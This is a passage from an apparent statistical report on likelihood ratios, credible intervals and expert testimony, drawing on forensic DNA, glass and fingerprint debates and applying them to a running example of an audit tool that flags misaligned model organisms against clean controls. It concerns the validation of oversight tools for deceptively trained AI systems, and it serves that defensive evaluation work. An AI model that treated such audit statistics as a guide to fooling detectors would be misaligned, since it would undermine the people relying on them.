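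Sjerps and colleagues had made a related point in *Uncertainty and LR*, where three experts use different datasets and obtain the same ratio. They consider it misleading not to tell the court that some of these results are more reliable than others. Taroni and colleagues deny that averaging over the unknown proportion loses information. They argue that the average takes the available information into account. Biedermann and colleagues add that the distribution of the unknown proportion is of no interest in itself.

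This reply does not help someone who could order more tests. That person may not need an interval, though, since "ten people, none with the profile" already conveys the problem. An interval is more useful when the ratio comes from a complicated model, because few readers could then judge from the counts how much the result might change.

### What counts as the evidence?

An integrated ratio depends on the database as well as on the match. If nobody in the database has the profile, an expert with a database of 100 people reports a ratio of 51.5, while an expert with a database of 1,000 reports 501.5 for the same stain and suspect.

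Sjerps calls this a "switcheroo". Some statisticians use "the evidence" to mean the observations, here the stain and the suspect's matching profile. Full Bayesians, in Sjerps's description, mean those observations and the database together. If full Bayesians present their result as the value of the evidence, a reader who takes "the evidence" in the narrower sense can't see why two experts value the same match so differently.

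Neither usage is mathematically better. The people in the database have nothing to do with the crime, so the database is equally probable whoever left the stain, and its likelihood ratio by itself is 1. The ratio for the match and the database together is therefore the same as the ratio for the match given the database. Sjerps objects to the label on the number, and the label is still a serious matter in a report for lay readers.

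Biedermann and colleagues see no problem with experts getting different figures from different samples, because an expert who learned of both samples would combine them. With all 1,100 people, the ratio would be 551.5. Two institutes that had tested the same audit tool on different models could pool their results in the same way. Until they did, each could avoid the confusion Sjerps describes by presenting its ratio as the strength of a flag given the institute's own tests.

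Sjerps finds the frequentist ratio hard to interpret as well. A strict frequentist assigns probabilities only to repeatable events, and "the suspect left this stain" is not one of them. Without probabilities for the two propositions, there are no prior odds for the ratio to multiply. Sjerps concludes that forensic reports need the best of both approaches.

### How to construct an interval

Some DNA experts already report a confidence or credible interval alongside the ratio, according to *An illustration of the effect of various sources of uncertainty*. The interval accounts for the database being only a sample of the population. Ommen's simple example can show two ways of calculating the interval. In it, 29 of 345 people, or 8.4%, have a profile that matches the trace, and dividing 1 by that share gives a ratio of 11.9.

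One method, the *bootstrap*, treats the database as a stand-in for the population. A computer draws 345 people from it at random, returning each person before the next draw, so some people appear several times and others not at all. It counts the matching profiles in this new database and calculates the ratio. After thousands of repetitions, the expert discards the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the ratios. The remaining ratios run from about 9 to 18, an approximate 95% confidence interval.

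In the other method, the expert combines a prior distribution with the data to get a posterior distribution, which shows how plausible each possible share is. With Ommen's prior, there is a 95% probability that the share lies between 5.8% and 11.7%. Dividing 1 by each end gives a credible interval of 8.6 to 17.1 for the ratio. Its midpoint is 12.8, higher than the integrated ratio of 11.7, so Ommen warns that anyone who treats the midpoint as the best estimate will overstate the evidence against the suspect.

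The two methods agree well here because there are plenty of data and the count is not zero. The bootstrap breaks down when nobody in the database has the profile, because every resampled database will also contain no matches. According to the ISFG slides, the bootstrap then needs an additional, arbitrary rule, while the Bayesian method can handle zeros. The running example has this problem because resampling 40 clean controls that had no false alarms will never produce a false alarm.

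DNA experts usually multiply the frequencies of many markers, but multiplying the ends of the markers' separate intervals gives too wide an interval for the whole profile. If each of two independent markers has a 2.5% chance of being more common than the upper end of its interval, the chance that both are is only 0.06%. With the bootstrap, the expert can instead calculate the whole profile's frequency from each resampled database. This partly answers Biedermann and colleagues, who doubt that intervals can be combined meaningfully, but it requires one expert to have all the data.

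In *Admitting to uncertainty in the LR* (2016), the statistician James Curran argues on practical grounds that reporting the uncertainty in the ratio is the best practice for now. The Bayes factor may replace it in time, but in his view experts could not yet calculate one "in all but the simplest of examples". Biedermann and colleagues answer that difficulty in using a concept does not show that the concept is wrong. They are right, but an expert with a case next week still needs a method that works. Curran's argument is weaker for an audit tool that only flags or clears a model, because the Bayes factor then takes one line to calculate and the difficulty lies in choosing the prior.

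### Can an expert's judgement include all the uncertainty?

Martire, Edmond and colleagues (2017), in *On the likelihood of "encapsulating all uncertainty"*, question Berger and Slooten's claims about what a single ratio can do. The group, three psychologists and a legal scholar, agrees that a frequentist confidence interval around a Bayes factor makes little sense. They also do not object to probabilities from a properly formulated Bayesian model that the court can inspect. They are concerned about ratios that experts produce from experience and introspection.

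When people judge from memory how common something is, they give too much weight to vivid cases and recall the first and last cases in a series better than those in between. They tend not to notice how their impressions arose, so they cannot correct for the distortion or describe it to a court. Experience makes judgement more reliable only if the environment is predictable enough to learn from and people find out when they were wrong. Martire and colleagues consider it an open question whether forensic experts work under those conditions.

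They also want courts to know how far qualified experts differ when they examine the same evidence. Wide disagreement suggests the strength of the evidence is very uncertain. Close agreement is reassuring but not sufficient, because experts with the same training may make the same mistake. Their judgements also need to be tested against known answers. Martire and colleagues do not say how an expert should report this kind of uncertainty.

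Asking how much data each expert used will not always settle a disagreement between them. In Martire and colleagues' example of the spelling "colour", one expert can use more records than the other only by making an extra assumption. The court has to decide which expert asked the better question, but a ratio reported alone does not show that they asked different questions.

Slooten and Berger reply that the ratio includes the uncertainty that an expert who reasons well has about the question they set out to answer. They say a court that doubts the expert's competence should allow for that in its own assessment. They agree that having several experts evaluate the same evidence can be useful, and that no theory of probability protects against every human failing. This position is reasonable, but it leaves out much of what Martire and colleagues meant by "all uncertainty", and a court can allow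 for an expert's weaknesses only if somebody tells it about them.

### The legal argument

Morrison also argues that American law requires something other than personal belief. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert testimony in US federal courts, then required the testimony to rest on sufficient facts or data and on reliable principles and methods that the expert had reliably applied to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court held that scientific knowledge means more than "subjective belief or unsupported speculation". It said a key question is whether a theory or technique can be tested and has been.

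Morrison takes this to mean that training and experience can qualify someone as an expert but do not by themselves justify admitting the expert's conclusions. Courts need a ratio that comes from relevant data and a procedure tested under conditions like those of the case. Martire and colleagues likewise doubt that a sincere statement of belief would satisfy courts that require reliable evidence.

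Biedermann and colleagues write that the only way to validate a single probability assessment is to check that it obeys the rules of probability. That claim fits badly with a legal standard under which courts consider whether anyone has tested the technique. However, Taroni and colleagues accept testing a method on simulated cases with known answers, and Morrison acknowledges that the subjectivists now recommend calculating the ratio from sample data with an explicit prior. Once the expert has stated the prior, others can repeat that calculation as easily as a frequentist one.

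The legal argument is therefore an objection to unsupported judgement, not to the integrated likelihood ratio. The passages Morrison quotes do not require an interval either. An audit tool with a validation set at least comes with test results, although a judge could still ask whether 60 models are enough data.

### Moving the ratio towards 1

Curran imagines a lawyer asking an expert whether the figure would change if the expert took another sample of 200 people. He says the best answer is that it would, and that the method has already taken this into account. Morrison quotes this advice to support a compromise that would let both camps give that answer without agreeing on what probability is.

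Morrison observes that the rival procedures have a similar practical effect. With an uninformative prior, one that favours no particular value, the integrated ratio is generally closer to 1 than the ratio of the observed rates. A frequentist who reports the end of the interval nearest to 1 also reports a more cautious figure. Both procedures move the result further towards 1 when there are fewer data.

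Morrison illustrates the Bayesian effect with eight sample measurements for each proposition, where a measurement can take any value. A frequentist fits a bell curve to each group and divides the height of one curve by the height of the other at the value observed in the case. With so few measurements, the Bayesian method produces lower and wider curves, and the ratio of their heights is closer to 1. An audit tool that gave each model a score instead of a verdict would produce measurements like these.

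The size of the shift depends on the procedure. The table compares Ommen's database with an invented one about a tenth of the size, using Ommen's prior and omitting the extra observation for the suspect:

| Matching profiles | Ratio from the observed share | Integrated ratio | Lower end of the 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 of 345 | 11.9 | 11.7 | 8.6 |
| 3 of 35 | 11.7 | 10.3 | 4.7 |

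Morrison claims only that the procedures move the ratio in the same direction, not that they give the same values. Even the direction can vary when the two groups differ in size. Suppose a tool flags 1 of 20 model organisms and 2 of 40 clean controls. The observed rates are equal, so their ratio is 1, but with a flat prior for each rate the integrated ratio is about 1.3. The prior pulls both rates towards 50%, and it pulls the smaller group's rate further.

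Morrison would let experts choose their own procedure, provided it is transparent, replicable and supported by tests under relevant conditions. A Bayesian expert should base the prior on relevant data or use a standard uninformative one, rather than rely on personal judgement alone. The court would receive one number instead of an interval or a distribution.

Subjectivists would have to change little under the compromise because they already report an integrated ratio, although they would still regard the lower end of an interval as an arbitrary choice. The compromise is harder to accept for those who want intervals, because a ratio of 6.5 that someone has moved towards 1 may still reflect either weak evidence or a small dataset. In response, Morrison proposes that experts measure the precision of their system separately and report it with the other validation results, to help the court decide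 whether to admit the evidence, but not use that measurement to move the ratio any closer to 1.

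## Should a decision-maker adopt the expert's ratio?

Both sides of the dispute over intervals assume that an expert calculates a likelihood ratio and a judge or jury then uses it. Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, two statisticians at NIST, argued in a 2017 paper that Bayes' rule does not support this division of labour. They say the rule describes how one person should revise their own beliefs, and does not justify multiplying one's prior odds by a ratio that somebody else calculated.

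### Whose ratio is it?

For a judge, Bayes' rule written out in full is:

judge's posterior odds = judge's prior odds × judge's likelihood ratio

The expert has a separate version, with the expert's own prior odds and ratio. The usual advice to courts mixes the two:

judge's posterior odds = judge's prior odds × expert's likelihood ratio

Lund and Iyer call this a hybrid and find no basis for it in Bayesian decision theory, which covers how one person should choose under uncertainty. That theory requires a person's beliefs to be consistent with one another, but it does not cover the transfer of information between people.

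The objection would matter little if every competent person arrived at the same ratio, but Lund and Iyer give several reasons why they might not. One is that people may disagree about how plausible each scenario is. In the earlier example, where clean but odd systems often set off the tool, an expert who thinks one clean system in a hundred is odd gets a ratio of about 70, while a regulator who thinks one in ten is odd gets 23, and neither has made a mistake. People must also choose a statistical model to turn data into probabilities, and several models may fit the same data. The slides on the US Department of Justice website list seven influences on a ratio, including the choice of population, the reference database and the treatment of measurement errors.

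Lund and Iyer accept that a judge may adopt the expert's ratio if it is close enough to the one the judge would have reached after carefully reviewing the same evidence. They think the expert's stated uncertainty should describe how far apart those two ratios could be. An interval for sampling error does not measure this gap, because it is calculated on the assumption that the expert's model is correct.

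### The lattice of assumptions

If an expert lists the assumptions behind a ratio, readers can judge whether the analysis was reasonable, but they can't see what other reasonable analyses would have found. Lund and Iyer therefore want the expert to recalculate the ratio under many sets of assumptions. The expert first states a criterion for calling a model plausible, then arranges the sets of assumptions in a diagram, the *lattice of assumptions*, from the most permissive at the top to the most restrictive at the bottom. For each set, the expert finds the lowest and highest ratios that any plausible model produces. These ranges form an *uncertainty pyramid*, which is wider at the top because looser assumptions allow more models.

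Lund and Iyer's main example is a standard teaching case in which someone has broken a window and the police find glass fragments on a suspect. The evidence is the refractive index (how strongly the glass bends light) of ten fragments from the window and five from the suspect. All fifteen values lie between 1.51840 and 1.51850. To calculate a likelihood ratio, the expert needs to know how much the index varies within one pane and how much it varies from window to window. Lund and Iyer use 49 measurements from a single pane for the first and measurements of 2,269 pieces of glass for the second.

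A well-known textbook assumes that the index within a pane follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and smooths the 2,269 values into a continuous curve. How much to smooth them is a matter of judgement. In a 2016 version of their paper, Lund and Iyer applied three of the textbook's curves to this case. The curves differed only in their smoothing, and they gave ratios of 196, 184 and 72.

Lund and Iyer then relaxed the assumption of a normal distribution. They drew a 95% confidence band around the data and called any distribution that stayed within the band plausible. Their lattice has the normal distribution near the bottom, all symmetrical distributions with one peak higher up, and all continuous distributions at the top. They found that these choices could change the ratio substantially. They said their ranges were probably too narrow, because they tried only a small subset of the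 distributions that met their criterion.

One distribution in the analysis is deliberately strange. It places as many windows as the band allows at exactly the average index of the fifteen fragments. With 2,269 pieces of glass, the band allows nearly 6% of all windows there, so a match on that index cannot have a likelihood ratio much above 17. Lund and Iyer include this distribution because an analyst who has set a criterion should not discard models that meet it but look unrealistic. That rule is sensible, but from a range of 17 to 196 a judge would learn as much about the looseness of the criterion as about the glass. The fall from 196 to 72 is more worrying because it comes from ordinary textbook choices.

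Another of Lund and Iyer's examples is closer to an audit tool with no observed false alarms. A program gave similarity scores to 10,000 pairs of simulated fingerprints from the same finger and 100,000 pairs from different fingers. No pair from different fingers scored above 36. For scores of 37 and 38, Lund and Iyer could calculate a lowest plausible ratio but no highest one, because even 100,000 comparisons were consistent with different fingers never producing such scores.

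In some cases, such as a good DNA sample from very few people, Lund and Iyer think that most reasonable analyses would agree and that most readers could accept the expert's likelihood ratio.

### The replies

In a NIST press release about the paper, Lund said, "Just because we have a tool, we should not assume it's good enough." Morrison (2017) replied within days in *A response to: "NIST experts urge caution"* that the two statisticians had raised some legitimate concerns but had attacked a straw man and rejected the good along with the bad.

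Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, also complain that Lund and Iyer are criticising a practice that does not exist and that nobody advocates. The paper's eleven authors include both Berger and Curran, who had disagreed about intervals. Gittelson and colleagues say everyone agrees that a decision-maker should not accept an expert's ratio without further consideration, and that courts often explore the basis of such a number at length. They consider it best current practice to present the ratio together with its basis, and would use ratios even where there are few data.

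Other defenders of the likelihood ratio relied on an argument by the British statistician I. J. Good. Suppose the value of a piece of evidence depends only on its probability if a claim is true and its probability if the claim is false. For a flag from an audit tool, these might be 90% and 5%. If an irrelevant fact is added to the evidence, such as a coin that came up heads, the probabilities of the flag and the heads together are 45% and 2.5%. The difference has halved, but the ratio is still 18. Since an irrelevant fact cannot change the value of the evidence, any measure of that value must depend on the ratio alone.

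Good's argument is a strong reason to measure evidence with a likelihood ratio. But it does not address Lund and Iyer's main point, because it does not specify whose probabilities go into the ratio.

In *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022), Lund and Iyer respond to the charge that nobody advocates the hybrid rule by quoting people who appear to. In 1992, Robertson and Vignaux suggested that an expert in a paternity case should tell the court that "my evidence multiplies the odds X times". Robertson also co-wrote the 2018 reply. Biedermann, Bozza and a colleague proposed similar wording in 2018 for an expert on disputed authorship. Lund and Iyer admit they know of nobody who explicitly tells decision-makers not to form their own ratio, but they think the usual presentation has that effect. They compare it to telling people they should have coffee, explaining that making it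 is your job, bringing them a cup, and then expecting them to make their own.

The quotations weaken the claim that nobody advocates the practice. They do not show how often judges and jurors simply adopt an expert's number, though the Law Commission in Britain warned in 2011 that people may defer to experts in this way. Both sides want the expert to explain the number in court and the recipient to question it. They differ more over what the expert should supply. Lund and Iyer put most weight on performance data, a record of what the expert's method produced when testers knew the right answers.

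### Alice and the fingerprint

Instead of adopting the expert's conclusion, a recipient could treat the expert's opinion as data. Lund and Iyer (2024) work through this approach in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations of Forensic Expert Opinions*, using a method that Peter Morris developed in the 1970s.

In the example, the recipient is Alice, a layperson who is good at probability. She wants to know whether a fingerprint on the doorknob of a burgled house came from a certain suspect. Bert, a fingerprint expert, reports an identification. Alice accepts as fact only that Bert made this report. She asks how probable the report would be if the print came from the suspect, and how probable it would be if it did not.

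Before she sees any test results, Alice assumes only that Bert has some skill, meaning that he reports identifications more often for matching prints than for non-matching ones, that the reverse is true of exclusions, and that "inconclusive" falls in between. She considers all rates that fit these assumptions equally plausible. When she averages over them, the probability of an identification is 8/15 if the prints match and 2/15 if they do not, so her likelihood ratio is 4. If she began with even odds, Bert's identification would raise her probability that the print is the suspect's to only 80%.

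Bert then gives her results from a black-box study of fingerprint examiners that Ulery and colleagues published in 2011:

| | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pairs | 3,663 | 1,856 | 450 | 5,969 |
| Non-matching pairs | 6 | 455 | 3,622 | 4,083 |

Examiners identified 61.4% of the matching pairs and 0.147% of the non-matching pairs. Dividing the first rate by the second gives about 418, but Lund and Iyer calculate that Alice's ratio is 358. Her figure is lower because she does not assume that the true rate of false identifications is exactly 6 in 4,083. Adding one imaginary case to each of the six counts also gives 358. Almost all of the drop comes from the one added false identification, which raises the rate of false identifications to 7 in 4,086, or 0.171%. The identification rate for matching pairs hardly changes.

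Alice's figure is an integrated likelihood ratio, the kind Taroni and colleagues recommend. She calculated it herself, using her own prior distribution, and her evidence is Bert's statement, not the print.

Her ratio also depends on the size of the study. If the proportions in the table stayed the same and only the number of pairs changed, adding one case to each count would give approximately these ratios:

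| Pairs in the study | Alice's ratio for an identification |
|---|---|
| 100 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 157 |
| 10,052 (the actual study) | 358 |
| 100,000 | 411 |

With still more pairs, the ratio would approach 418, but slowly, because false identifications are rare. A study of 1,000 pairs would contain about 400 non-matching pairs, which would produce fewer than one false identification on average. Alice's ratios for inconclusive results and exclusions change very little after about 500 pairs. Lund and Iyer conclude that there is no number of tests at which a method becomes "validated". An expert who says only that a method has been validated leaves out the number of tests, their conditions, and their results.

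Test results can also change the meaning of an opinion. In the fingerprint study, examiners answered "inconclusive" 2.8 times as often for matching pairs as for non-matching ones. A firearms study by Baldwin and colleagues (2014) had the opposite result. Examiners answered "inconclusive" in 11 of 1,090 comparisons of cartridge cases from the same gun and in 735 of 2,180 comparisons of cases from different guns, so the answer was about 33 times as probable if the guns were different. On these figures, "inconclusive" is good evidence for the defendant, though a juror might suppose that the examiner had found nothing useful. Lund and Iyer's simple calculation ignores laboratory policies that restrict when an examiner may exclude a gun.

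### When the expert reports a ratio or a range

Bert might report a likelihood ratio instead of an identification. If he says his ratio is a billion, Alice still has to ask how often he would say that about matching and non-matching prints. Without test results she has little idea, so her own ratio is only about 2.

Test results make Bert more persuasive, but Alice need not adopt his ratio. In Lund and Iyer's illustration, Bert's ratios in tests are typically around 10⁸ for matching prints and 10⁻¹²·⁵ for non-matching ones, with a standard deviation of five powers of ten in both groups. Suppose these figures are exact and the exponents are normally distributed. Bert would then be about 10,000 times as likely to report a ratio of a billion for matching prints as for non-matching ones. Alice should therefore use a ratio of about 10,000, however many more tests Bert completes.

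Bert might also report a range, such as 100 million to 10 billion. Berger and Slooten challenged supporters of intervals to explain how anyone could use one to update their odds. Lund and Iyer answer that this is difficult only if someone tries to put Bert's range directly into Bayes' rule. Alice instead treats the range as another piece of data. She estimates how probable it is that Bert would report this range if the prints match and if they do not, then calculates a single ratio from the two probabilities. That ratio may lie outside his range. If she has no record of the ranges Bert has reported in tests, this one will have little effect on her odds.

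This answers Berger and Slooten's challenge in principle, but it does not make a range a good way to report. Alice now needs a prior distribution for pairs of numbers, which makes the calculation harder. Lund and Iyer say that an expert who also supplies performance data would do better to report something simple, such as a category or a single number. They see more need for a range when the expert does not plan to supply such data. The expert should then acknowledge that other opinions are possible and describe how thoroughly they explored the alternatives, for example by fitting several models or consulting several experts. Iyer had similarly said on the NIST panel on intervals that experts have a duty to reveal any imprecision in their results that comes from assumptions.

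The hybrid rule also fails when two experts disagree. If Bert reports a ratio of 1,000 and Carla, the expert for the defence, reports 10 for the same print, nobody can adopt both. Alice instead asks how probable this pair of reports is under each proposition. She cannot just multiply the two ratios, because she has to consider whether Bert and Carla tend to make the same mistakes.

Lund and Iyer acknowledge that real jurors are unlikely to do these calculations. They offer Alice's prior distributions only as placeholders, and they assume that the test cases are representative of the case at hand. Alice's method can also leave out information that Bert has. Her ratio of 358 is an average over easy and difficult prints, while Bert has examined this print and may have good reason to consider it unusually clear. His ratio could include that information, but hers includes it only if his report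 and the test results distinguish clear prints from poor ones.

### What a regulator would need

For a breach finding, the decision-maker might be a regulator or a treaty body. Suppose it receives the raw counts from the running example. With a flat prior for each rate, it can calculate the integrated ratio of about 36 itself. If a regulator considers only 20 of the 40 clean controls relevant to the system under investigation, it can leave out the rest, and the ratio falls to 19. Members of a treaty body who disagree about the prior can each do the calculation with their own and see how much the ratio changes.

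A regulator that receives only the developer's figure of 36 cannot do any of this. It would have to treat the figure as Alice treats Bert's billion, and ask how often the developer would report 36 for a misaligned system and for a clean one. It has no past reports to help it answer, since no developer is known to have published a likelihood ratio for misalignment. The developer also has an interest in the outcome. A careful regulator would therefore give the figure little weight, even if it were 36,000.

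The case for supplying counts is stronger here than in fingerprint work. A tool that only flags or clears a system gives no further detail about the individual case, so a regulator who receives the counts loses none. A regulator can also hire someone to do the calculation more easily than a jury can. With the counts, it can still adopt an outside expert's ratio, but it can first check whether its own assumptions would lead to a similar figure. Gittelson and colleagues' advice to present a ratio with its basis would meet the same need if the basis includes the counts.

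Lund and Iyer want experts to publish a table with one row for each test, showing the circumstances and the result, because an overall error rate averages over conditions that a reader may want to keep separate. For an audit tool, each row could record how the test model's developers trained it, what access the tool had and whether it returned a flag. Suppose the tool flagged all 12 model organisms that learned the trait from written examples, but only 6 of the 8 that learned it through rewards. The total of 18 out of 20 would conceal this difference. A regulator investigating a system trained mainly through rewards might prefer to start from 6 out of 8.

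## What ratio do the competing methods give when the validation set is small?

In the running example, the audit tool flagged 18 of 20 model organisms and none of 40 clean controls. Dividing the observed rates gives an infinite likelihood ratio for a flag. The methods that avoid this give point estimates from about 10 to about 72, and a 95% credible interval runs from about 10 to 1,400.

### Averaging over the unknown rates

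The integrated likelihood ratio depends on the prior distribution for each rate, which acts like a few imaginary test models added to the real ones. A flat prior adds one flagged and one unflagged model to each group, which gives the ratio of 36 calculated earlier:

average detection rate / average false-alarm rate = (19/22) / (1/42) = 86.4% / 2.38% = 36

Another standard choice is the Jeffreys prior, which adds half a flagged model and half an unflagged one to each group and gives more weight than the flat prior to rates near 0 and 100%. The average detection rate is then 18.5/21, or 88.1%, the average false-alarm rate is 0.5/41, or 1.22%, and the ratio is 72.

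Both priors add the same number of imaginary models to a group of 20 as to a group of 40, which creates a small bias. In an earlier example, a tool that flagged 1 of 20 organisms and 2 of 40 controls got a ratio of 1.3 with a flat prior, although the observed rates were equal. *A method to convert traditional fingerprint ACE / ACE-V outputs* (Morrison, 2022) avoids this bias by dividing one imaginary flag and one imaginary non-flag between the groups in proportion to their size, so the organisms get a third of each and the controls get two thirds. The ratio in that example then becomes exactly 1. In the running example, the average detection rate is 18⅓ / 20⅔, or 88.7%, the average false-alarm rate is ⅔ / 41⅓, or 1.61%, and the ratio is 55.

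### Using bounds on the rates

An investigator who wants a cautious figure can use the highest false-alarm rate reasonably compatible with the data. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of no false alarms in 40 controls is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰. This probability falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or 7.2%, which is the exact one-sided 95% upper bound. Dividing the observed detection rate of 90% by 7.2% gives a likelihood ratio of about 12.

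That calculation treats the detection rate as known. The corresponding lower bound on the detection rate is 71.7%, because a tool with that rate would flag 18 or more of 20 organisms only 5% of the time. Dividing 71.7% by 7.2% gives a ratio of 9.9.

The lower bound of 9.9 on the ratio is guaranteed to hold in only about 90% of repeated studies, because it combines two bounds that each hold in at least 95%. Using 97.5% bounds on each rate (68.3% and 8.8%) raises the guarantee to 95% and lowers the bound on the ratio to 7.8.

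Medical researchers also have to deal with tests that produce no false alarms. *The Performance of In Silico Prediction Tools for Variant Curation* evaluates programs that predict which genetic variants cause cancer. In 37% of the tests, the program raised no false alarms. To calculate confidence intervals for those tests, the researchers started from the false-alarm rate at which a program would raise no false alarms half the time. For 40 controls, that rate is 1 − 0.5^(1/40), or 1.7%, and dividing 90% by it gives a ratio of 52. This calculation differs from the one for the upper bound only in using 50% instead of 5%, which makes the ratio four times as large.

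### The distribution of the ratio

A simulation can show the range of plausible ratios. With flat priors, a computer draws a detection rate at random from its posterior (a beta distribution with parameters 19 and 3) and a false-alarm rate from its own (parameters 1 and 41). It divides the first by the second, repeats this thousands of times and sorts the results. The middle 95% of the ratios run from about 9.9 to 1,400, and the median is about 51. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the same procedure for comparing two language models by their odds ratio, which is also a quotient of uncertain quantities.

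The table gives the results for the running example, and for a variation in which the tool also flagged one of the 40 controls:

| Method | No false alarms in 40 | One false alarm in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rates | infinite | 36 |
| Integrated ratio, Jeffreys priors | 72 | 24 |
| Integrated ratio, Morrison's weighted priors | 55 | 22 |
| Observed detection rate over the rate that gives no false alarms half the time | 52 | not needed |
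| Integrated ratio, flat priors | 36 | 18 |
| Observed detection rate over 95% upper bound on false-alarm rate | 12 | 8.0 |
| 95% lower bound on detection rate over 95% upper bound on false-alarm rate | 9.9 | 6.3 |
| 95% credible interval, flat priors | 9.9 to 1,400 | 6.6 to 145 |

These figures do not all measure the same thing. Someone who accepts the flat priors should multiply their prior odds by 36. The figure of 9.9 is a probable lower bound on the true ratio, so using it in Bayes' rule would understate the evidence. The figures of 36 and 72 do conflict, because both are meant for multiplying prior odds, and the data cannot show which prior is right.

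### Why the answers differ so much

The false-alarm rate accounts for nearly all the uncertainty in the ratio (more than 99% of the variance on a logarithmic scale). With the false-alarm rate fixed at its average of 2.38%, the ratio varies only from 29 to 41 as the detection rate varies over its 95% credible interval (70% to 97%). With the detection rate fixed at 86.4%, the ratio varies from 10 to 1,400 as the false-alarm rate varies over its own interval (0.06% to 8.6%).

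The prior therefore matters mainly through the false-alarm rate. Replacing the flat priors with Jeffreys priors raises the average detection rate by only 2%, but it halves the average false-alarm rate and so doubles the ratio. The next table keeps the flat prior for the detection rate and changes only the prior for the false-alarm rate:

| Imaginary controls in the prior | Average false-alarm rate before testing | Ratio after no false alarms in 40 | Ratio after one false alarm in 40 |
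|---|---|---|---|
| 1 flagged, 1 not | 50% | 36 | 18 |
| 0.5 flagged, 0.5 not | 50% | 71 | 24 |
| 0.1 flagged, 0.1 not | 50% | 347 | 32 |
| 1 flagged, 9 not | 10% | 43 | 22 |
| 1 flagged, 99 not | 1% | 121 | 60 |

The top three priors have the same average and contain very little information, yet their ratios differ almost tenfold when there are no false alarms. The prior in the bottom row is equivalent to 100 imaginary controls, so it influences the result more than the 40 real ones do. An expert who used it would need evidence for it, even though it may seem more sensible for a tool that isn't supposed to flag clean models.

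A DNA ratio is less sensitive to the prior because it counts the suspect's own profile as an observation. *Bayesian approach to LR assessment in case of rare type match* (2015) compares that ratio with a shortcut that, like the false-alarm calculation, lacks this extra observation. For a database of 100 people without the profile, lowering α from 1 to 0.1 (with β at 1) raises the full ratio from 51.5 to 93 and the shortcut from 102 to 1,011.

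A large study with a few errors does not have this problem. The fingerprint study that Lund and Iyer used contained 6 false identifications, and adding half an imaginary case to each count instead of a whole one raises the ratio only from 358 to 386.

The choice of prior also greatly changes the upper end of the credible interval. The interval runs from about 14 to 72,000 with Jeffreys priors and from about 10 to 1,400 with flat priors. The lower end is much more stable because it depends on how high the false-alarm rate might be, which 40 clean results do limit. The upper end depends on how close to zero the rate might be, and 40 controls provide very little information about that. An investigator who reports the interval should not treat its two ends as equally well established.

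### Why not report the mean?

The mean of the simulated ratios is infinite in the running example, so it can't be used as the reported ratio. With flat priors, the probability that the false-alarm rate lies between 0.01% and 0.1% is about 3.6%, and the ratio is then between about 860 and 8,600. These cases add about 80 to the mean. A rate between 0.001% and 0.01% is roughly a tenth as probable, but the ratios are ten times as large, so these cases also add about 80. Each further tenfold step towards zero adds about the same amount, and the number of steps is unlimited.

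A computer will still print a mean, because it draws only a finite number of ratios. The mean tends to rise the longer the simulation runs, and it jumps whenever the computer draws a tiny false-alarm rate. Two analysts with identical data and priors could report very different means just because they ran the simulation for different lengths of time.

With flat priors and one false alarm among the controls, the mean is finite, at 35, but still almost twice the integrated ratio of 18.

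### The effect of one false alarm

Changing the verdict on one control affects some methods much more than others. The ratio of the observed rates falls from infinity to 36. The integrated ratio falls by half with flat priors and by two thirds with Jeffreys priors, while the two figures based on bounds fall by a little over a third. The results also agree more closely after the change. Jeffreys priors give a ratio only a third higher than flat priors do, and the upper end of the credible interval falls from 1,400 to 145.

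The ratio of the observed rates with one false alarm is almost the same as the flat-prior ratio with none, because the flat prior adds one imaginary false alarm. Anyone who thinks 36 is too low for a tool with no false alarms on clean models is in effect objecting to that addition, and should say what fraction of a false alarm they would add instead.

A single verdict can change for trivial reasons. The scoring program in an earlier example counted an empty file as a covert violation, and a similar mistake on one control would cut the ratio in half. An investigator could catch such mistakes by examining each flagged control by hand. But if they remove false alarms they can explain, they also need to examine the flag on the system under investigation just as closely. Otherwise the false-alarm rate is for a stricter procedure than the one that produced the evidence.

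### Intervals in small AI evaluations

AI researchers have the same difficulty when they test a model on only a few questions. They usually calculate error bars with a normal approximation based on the central limit theorem (the "CLT" in Bowyer and colleagues' title), according to which the average of a large sample varies from sample to sample roughly as a bell curve does. For an observed rate *r* from *N* tests, the 95% interval is *r* ± 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*N*). In the running example, this formula fails for both rates:

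| Method | Detection rate (18 of 20) | False-alarm rate (0 of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 77% to 103% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson interval | 70% to 97% | 0% to 8.8% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval | 68% to 99% | 0% to 8.8% |
| Credible interval, flat prior | 70% to 97% | 0.06% to 8.6% |

An interval based on sampling variation at the observed rate can include impossible values, such as a detection rate of 103%. If 40 tests produce no false alarms, it can also shrink to a false alarm rate of exactly zero, which 40 tests can't establish. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real results from a 20-question test of tool use. The Wilson interval avoids them by calculating the expected sampling variation from each possible true rate instead.

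Bowyer and colleagues also simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, where they knew the model's true success rate, and measured how often each kind of interval contained it. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also performed badly. Wilson intervals and credible intervals with a flat prior came close to 95% at every size, and exact intervals were wider than necessary.

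They drew the true success rates evenly from 0 to 100%, which matches the flat prior. They report that Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal approximation when they drew the rates differently. But an audit tool's false-alarm rate may be more extreme than most success rates. A tool that flags one clean model in 2,000 would raise no false alarms in 40 controls 98% of the time. The credible interval would then start at 0.06%, just above the true rate of 0.05%. For a tool this good, the "95%" interval would therefore nearly always miss the true rate and make the tool look worse than it is.

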